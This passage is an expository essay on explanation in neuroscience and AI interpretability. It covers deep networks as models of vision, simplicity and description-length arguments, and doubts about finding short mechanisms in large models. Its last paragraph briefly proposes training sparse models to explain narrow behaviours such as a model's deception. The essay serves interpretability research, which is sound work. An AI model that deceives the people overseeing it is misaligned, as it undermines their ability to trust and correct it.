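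The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins reject the assumption that a large network can't explain anything until someone gives a shorter account of it. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, reports Cao and Yamins's view that a network can be a "runnable abstraction" of the visual system. Such a network leaves out most of the biology but keeps an organisation that the brain shares, and anyone can run it to see what follows.

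Defenders of this view point out that every scientific model leaves things out, and that people can use a model without understanding each detail. Cao and Yamins also argue that hard tasks help researchers find the right model. Fewer systems can solve a hard task than an easy one, so a network that solves a hard task is more likely to resemble the brain.

Critics reply that modeling the brain with a neural network explains one thing nobody understands with another. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, recalls the old remark that the best model of a cat is another cat, ideally the same one. Such a model would predict perfectly but teach us nothing new. Researchers also usually link a network to the brain by fitting a weighted sum of the network's units to each neuron's activity, which makes the link hard to interpret.

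Some direct evidence counts against a simple match between network layers and brain areas. Colaço and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Sexton and Love fed recorded brain activity into a network. Activity from early visual areas supported the network's categorisation only when they fed it into a late layer, though a layer-by-layer match would predict an early one. Other claims about what the brain and the network share could still be true.

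Colaço and colleagues advise asking which features of a network someone attributes to the brain, and what those features explain. We might learn something about vision from a network's sequence of stages even if its learning rule is nothing like the brain's. Anyone who names those features has begun a shorter explanation, and the rest of the network's weights are then useful mainly for testing it.

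### Whether simpler explanations are more likely to be true

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count simplicity among the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They mention a case in which two teams studied how networks solve the same mathematical task and proposed contradictory mechanisms, both of which had seemed valid. Researchers need a principled reason to choose between such accounts.

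Their argument is about explanations that can absorb any result. If a theorist can add an exception whenever a prediction fails, the theory will fit the data and say little about what comes next. They therefore look for explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small change improves the score

log(accuracy) − complexity.

Accuracy here means the probability that the explanation gives to the data. The score is the logarithm of this probability minus the length of the explanation. If both are in bits, the score is the description length with the sign reversed. Adding an exception to the explanation improves the score only if it saves more bits in describing errors than it takes to state.

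Thompson objects that the truth may be complicated. She quotes a comparison between a fixed preference for simplicity and a broken thermometer that always reads zero, which may happen to be right but doesn't respond to the temperature. She adds that what scientists find intelligible changes over time, so a model that seems opaque now may become easy to use as people develop better tools and concepts.

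Description length partly answers the first objection, because enough evidence can justify any amount of real complexity. For one neuron in the V4 example, it favors the compact model with a million responses and the large model with a billion. This still doesn't show that a mechanism people find easy to follow is more likely to be right, since description length measures bits, not readability.

### If there is no short mechanism to find

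Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott published the commentary *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability* in *AI Frontiers* in 2025. Circuit researchers know the criticism, and *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) cites it. Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubt is reasonable because a complex skill may depend on too many interacting details for any short account to capture, as Lillicrap and Kording argued about Go. Anyone who insists on a short mechanism would then either fail to find one or settle for one that leaves out most of the skill.

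Researchers who look for mechanisms concede much of this. Gao and colleagues say that more capable language models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Wichmann and Geirhos accept that simple models may never predict human object recognition well.

Readability may depend partly on how people train a network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) followed up the OpenAI work and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. This makes it less likely that every network that can write code must be opaque. But explaining each of a million weights separately would take a very long document, and the same weight can do different things in different circuits.

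Gao and colleagues offer two other answers. Software could read circuits that are too large for people, which would keep the mechanism but give up brevity. Researchers could also train a sparse model to match a large one only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing a request. That would leave most of the large model unexplained, but it would take much less work than explaining everything and could be useful even if the model's other skills have no short description.
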